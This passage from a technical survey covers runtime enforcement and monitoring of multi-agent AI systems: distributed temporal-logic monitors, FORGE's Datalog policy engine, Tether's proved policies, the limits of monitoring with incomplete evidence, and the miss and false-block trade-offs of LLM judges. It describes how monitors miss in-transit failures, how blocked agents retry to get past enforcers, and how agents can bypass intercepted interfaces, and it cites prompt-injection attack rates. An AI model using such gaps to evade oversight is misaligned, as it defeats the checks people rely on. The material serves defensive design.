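3. It updates its agent's variables, evaluates every part of the formulas and stores the results.

The test runner evaluates the "since" formula over its own history and sends the result to the committer, so the committer doesn't need the full history. Each agent can evaluate such a formula one event at a time, because φ S ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

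The next table shows one possible run, without the security agent and the start of the tests. Each clock belongs to the agent where the event happens, and its entries count the events of the test runner, the orchestrator that proposes merges, and the committer.

| Event | Clock afterwards | Test status visible to the committer |
|---|---|---|
| Test runner records a pass | (1, 0, 0) | none |
| Test runner sends the result | (2, 0, 0) | none |
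| Committer receives the result | (2, 0, 1) | passed |
| Test runner records a failure in a later check | (3, 0, 0) | passed |
| Test runner sends the failure | (4, 0, 0) | passed |
| Orchestrator proposes the merge | (0, 1, 0) | passed |
| Committer receives the proposal | (2, 1, 2) | passed |
| Committer evaluates the condition | (2, 1, 3) | passed |
| Committer merges | (2, 1, 4) | passed |
| Committer receives the failure | (4, 1, 5) | failed |

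The merge goes ahead although a test has already failed, because the message reporting the failure is still in transit. A monitor that read a log sorted by sending time would have blocked the merge. The clocks do protect against messages that arrive in the wrong order. If the failure message arrived before an earlier pass message, the pass would have a lower count for the test runner and could not overwrite the newer status.

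Bollig's method guarantees that the committer never merges in conflict with the information that has reached it. The committer can still merge after a failed test if it has not yet received the result, just as enforcer D cannot act on a report from T that has not arrived. A designer could prevent this by adding a "finished" status, which the test runner sets only after its last check of a version, and making the committer wait for it. No test of that version could then fail later, but every merge would have to wait for the slowest test.

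Bollig proved that the value each agent computes equals the formula's defined meaning at that event. The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the definitions, the update procedure and the theorem. The machine-checked proof treats the tables as mathematical functions, so it does not cover the finite tables in the program or the code that evaluates formulas on them.

For the complete merge condition with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With a different formula, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the extra data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. The largest test, with 128 basic conditions and 128 variables, took about 3 milliseconds per message and added 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and sending the messages.

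Writing the conditions correctly is also difficult. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write workflows from two short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked, but one draft put "since" outside the @ operator, so it applied to the wrong agent's history. The coding agent found the mistake with tests it had written.

### Asking a shared engine

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for the second design. It proposes one policy engine with shared state for the whole fleet, because interactions between agents create compliance problems that no single agent can resolve. For example, agent 1 might read a confidential file and send a summary to agent 2, which then tries to email the summary to a customer. Agent 1 is allowed to read the file and agent 2 is allowed to send email, so the violation is visible only when the two actions are considered together.

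FORGE, a system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, makes this connection with an event graph. The graph records messages, tool calls and their results, with an edge from one event to another if the second may depend on the first. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. A simplified version of one of the paper's policies is:

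```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule marks the confidential file as secret. The second rule passes the mark to agent 1's summary and then to agent 2's email, and it would work the same way through any number of agents. The third rule then blocks the email. Datalog suits enforcement because evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, and for a fixed policy the time it takes is polynomial in the number of facts.

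Before an action takes effect, FORGE intercepts it, waits until the engine has received every event the action depends on, and evaluates the rules. Any rule that denies the action overrides those that allow it. If FORGE blocks the action, it sends the agent the reason so the agent can correct the problem and try again.

FORGE treats each language-model output as dependent on every message the model received, without trying to work out which ones the model actually used. This can block harmless actions in the same way as taint tracking. A missing edge is worse, because the engine would then overlook a real dependency. Palumbo and colleagues therefore guarantee enforcement only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and gives the engine facts that correctly describe the relevant events and dependencies.

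One of FORGE's policies resembles the merge condition. A coding agent may publish its changes only if a passing security scan has followed every edit. The scan must depend on the edit, so an earlier scan does not count. In one example, the agent wrote a database query that attackers could manipulate, and its unit tests passed. FORGE blocked publication because no scan had covered the edit. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and repaired the query before publishing.

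A shared engine can still miss a test failure that is in transit. FORGE numbers the events it records, and the engine waits only for those that the proposed action depends on. Suppose a test failure is event 41, the committer's proposal depends on nothing after event 38, and the engine has received only the events up to 39. The engine can then allow the merge, even if the policy forbids merging after any recorded failure. Making the engine wait for the latest recorded event would prevent this but add delay. The engine would still miss a failure that FORGE has not yet recorded, so the rule is fully enforced only if "a test has failed" means that the failure is on record.

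Palumbo and colleagues tested cross-agent rules on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug is associated with a health outcome. An agent may query a database of drug labels only with a supervisor's approval for its current session, and only for a user with the right role. The table gives results for 15 trials with GPT-4.1, an older model.

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
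|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized queries | 40 | 0 |
| Correct assessments | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average time per trial | 59.4 s | 67.3 s |
| Average cost per trial | $0.059 | $0.071 |

Most of the extra time and cost came from agents that tried a query, had it blocked, requested approval and tried again.

A stricter policy can prevent an agent from completing many more ordinary tasks while adding little security. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, an agent without FORGE completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. When FORGE blocked every consequential action after the agent had read untrusted content, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks, and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Under a finer policy, which checked whether the user had requested each action, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

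### Checking the policy itself

An engine enforces its rules even when they contain mistakes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a written policy has the consequences its author intended. Its system controls a single agent that runs commands on a computer. The system runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, records what the command does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them.

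The policy refers to 11 abstract actions, such as reading a file, copying it or uploading it. Files and the agent's context, meaning the information the language model has received, carry labels from "public" to "secret". One intended invariant is that secret data never enters the context. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace:

- At the start, the context contains nothing secret.
- Only two of the abstract actions can raise the label of the context, reading a resource and receiving data from a network. The policy blocks both when the source is secret.
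- A copy of a secret file is also labelled secret, so copying the file first does not get around the policy.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of allowed actions. If the policy lacked the rule about network data, the method could instead produce a counterexample in which the agent receives secret data from a network. Sistla and colleagues use a language model to find proofs and counterexamples, which Lean then checks. They proved seven invariants this way for a policy with 24 rules.

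The proof applies to real commands only if Tether translates them into the right abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by carrying out the same data transfers through many operating-system mechanisms. On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs whose actions it could fully trace, and 4.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers excluded runs with effects that Tether does not model, such as database operations, and runs whose only harm lay in the meaning of the code an agent wrote.

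Like other enforcers that check one trace at a time, Tether cannot enforce liveness properties or precisely guarantee hyperproperties. Extending its proofs to a group of agents would require a separate context label for each agent and an abstract action for messages between them. Otherwise, one agent could pass secret data to another without changing any label.

### What a shared engine costs

With Causal Past Logic, every monitor has to trust the tables it receives, but no component needs all the information. A shared engine like FORGE's concentrates both trust and information in one place. Anyone who controls the engine can approve any action, and its event graph is as attractive to intruders as a central monitor's records. FORGE also cannot check actions that bypass the software interfaces it intercepts, such as an agent's code writing data directly to a network connection.

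Computing a decision adds little delay. With 32 agents working at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the engine and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agents. In a test with recorded requests, it handled about 24,000 decisions per second. A distant engine would add a network round trip to every action.

If the agents cannot reach the engine, they must either stop or act unchecked. FORGE can run several workers, each with its own copy of the graph, so the group can continue if one worker fails. But all the workers depend on the service that records events.

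The engine may also be running while some of its evidence is missing. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, proved that this forces a central monitor to give up one of three things: always being right, always giving a definite verdict, and always answering by a deadline. The result holds for violations that only events from at least two components can prove. Applied to the deployment rule, the proof compares two runs:

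| Run | What happened | What the monitor has received | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *fail, deploy*, but the report of the failure is lost | *deploy* | violation |
| 2 | *deploy* | *deploy* | no violation |

The monitor must return the same verdict in both runs, so any definite verdict is wrong in one of them. It can avoid the error by returning "unknown", but an enforcer would still have to allow or block the deployment.

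Agents can make such cases rarer by numbering their events. If event 7 arrives without event 6, the monitor can detect that event 6 is missing. To reveal a loss at the end of a sequence, each agent must also regularly report its highest number so far, even when nothing has happened. This takes at least one message per agent in every reporting period. Agents must also report when they join or leave so that the monitor can determine whose reports to expect. Kekatos and colleagues tested these measures on a robot swarm whose plans came from a language model. A coordinator without these measures wrongly reported three times that all was well, while one with them never did.

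### Enforcers that misjudge

Errors can come from missing events, but also from rules that depend on what a text means, which only a fallible judge can decide. In another test of FORGE, a manager's agent asks a personal agent when its user is free, and the reply must not give reasons for the user's absences. A language model checks the reply and rejects the first draft, which mentions doctor's appointments. The second draft gives only times. Palumbo and colleagues point out that private information will leak if the checker overlooks a cleverly worded reason. Their rules about which agent may question which other agent avoid this risk because they require no judgement of meaning.

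A judge of this kind typically gives each action a score, and the enforcer blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer violations through (misses) but blocks more compliant actions (false blocks). When the enforcer's decisions don't affect which actions arrive, *What Can Be Enforced?* describes the best possible trade-off by a curve, roc(β), which is the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with a miss rate of at most β, given the same information about each action. The best rule blocks the actions whose evidence is most typical of violations relative to compliant actions. Combining several judges cannot improve on this curve unless they add information.

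The paper tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 harmful goals. It used known violations to set a threshold with a guaranteed maximum miss rate. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, an older open model, missed only about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. Much of this overblocking came from having few examples. Each calculation used about half of the 35 violations, so the method had to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 examples, and with fewer the method blocks everything.

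Such measurements can also mislead, because a blocked agent usually tries something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* illustrates this with a small model in which the episode ends if the enforcer allows the agent's first proposal. If the enforcer blocks it, the agent makes a second and final proposal.

| First score | How often | First proposal is a violation | Second proposal, after a block, is a violation |
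|---|---|---|---|
| high | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

Suppose the enforcer blocks high scores and allows low ones. It lets through violations that score low on the first proposal, in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of episodes. Blocked agents then make a second proposal, which always gets a low score, so the enforcer allows it. This adds violations in another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of episodes, for a total of 36%. An enforcer that remembers the first score can do much better, because it can block the second proposal after a high score and allow it after a low one.

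The paper also proves that recordings of unguarded agents cannot reveal this effect in general, because two agents can behave identically when neither is blocked and still react differently to a block. Designers therefore have to run agents with the enforcer in place to detect it. In the paper's test on 389 tasks containing hidden harmful instructions, one enforcer prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. A second enforcer prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it.

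Blocking an action and explaining why can also help agents complete their tasks. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues found that agents' success rate was 31.1 percentage points higher with FORGE than without it, counting only the combinations of task and model in which FORGE had blocked at least one action. The explanations gave the agents a chance to correct their mistakes.

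In a decentralized system, the errors of several enforcers combine. Suppose ten enforcers must all consent to an action, and each wrongly blocks 2% of compliant actions. If their errors are independent, the share of compliant actions that at least one of them blocks is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%.

Over a task of 20 actions, the chance that no enforcer wrongly intervenes is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. To keep the combined rate at 2% per action, each enforcer could wrongly block only about 0.2% of compliant actions, and by the trade-off above, each would then usually miss more violations.

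If the enforcers' mistakes aren't independent, *What Can Be Enforced?* gives only bounds on the combined false-block rate. It is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of them all, here between 2% and 20%. It is 2% if the enforcers always make the same mistakes, which might nearly happen if they all use the same language model. But they would then tend to miss the same violations. If each missed 10% of violations, always the same ones, the group would also miss 10%, whereas two enforcers that each missed 10% independently would together miss only 1%.

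Even when local enforcers make independent errors, they often cannot catch the violations another one misses, because only one of them may observe the evidence. If only one of ten enforcers can observe it and that enforcer misses 10% of violations, the group also misses 10%, while the other nine still add false blocks. A designer can avoid many of these false blocks by using only the enforcers whose observations are relevant to an action. If only two of the ten are used, the combined false-block rate is about 4%.
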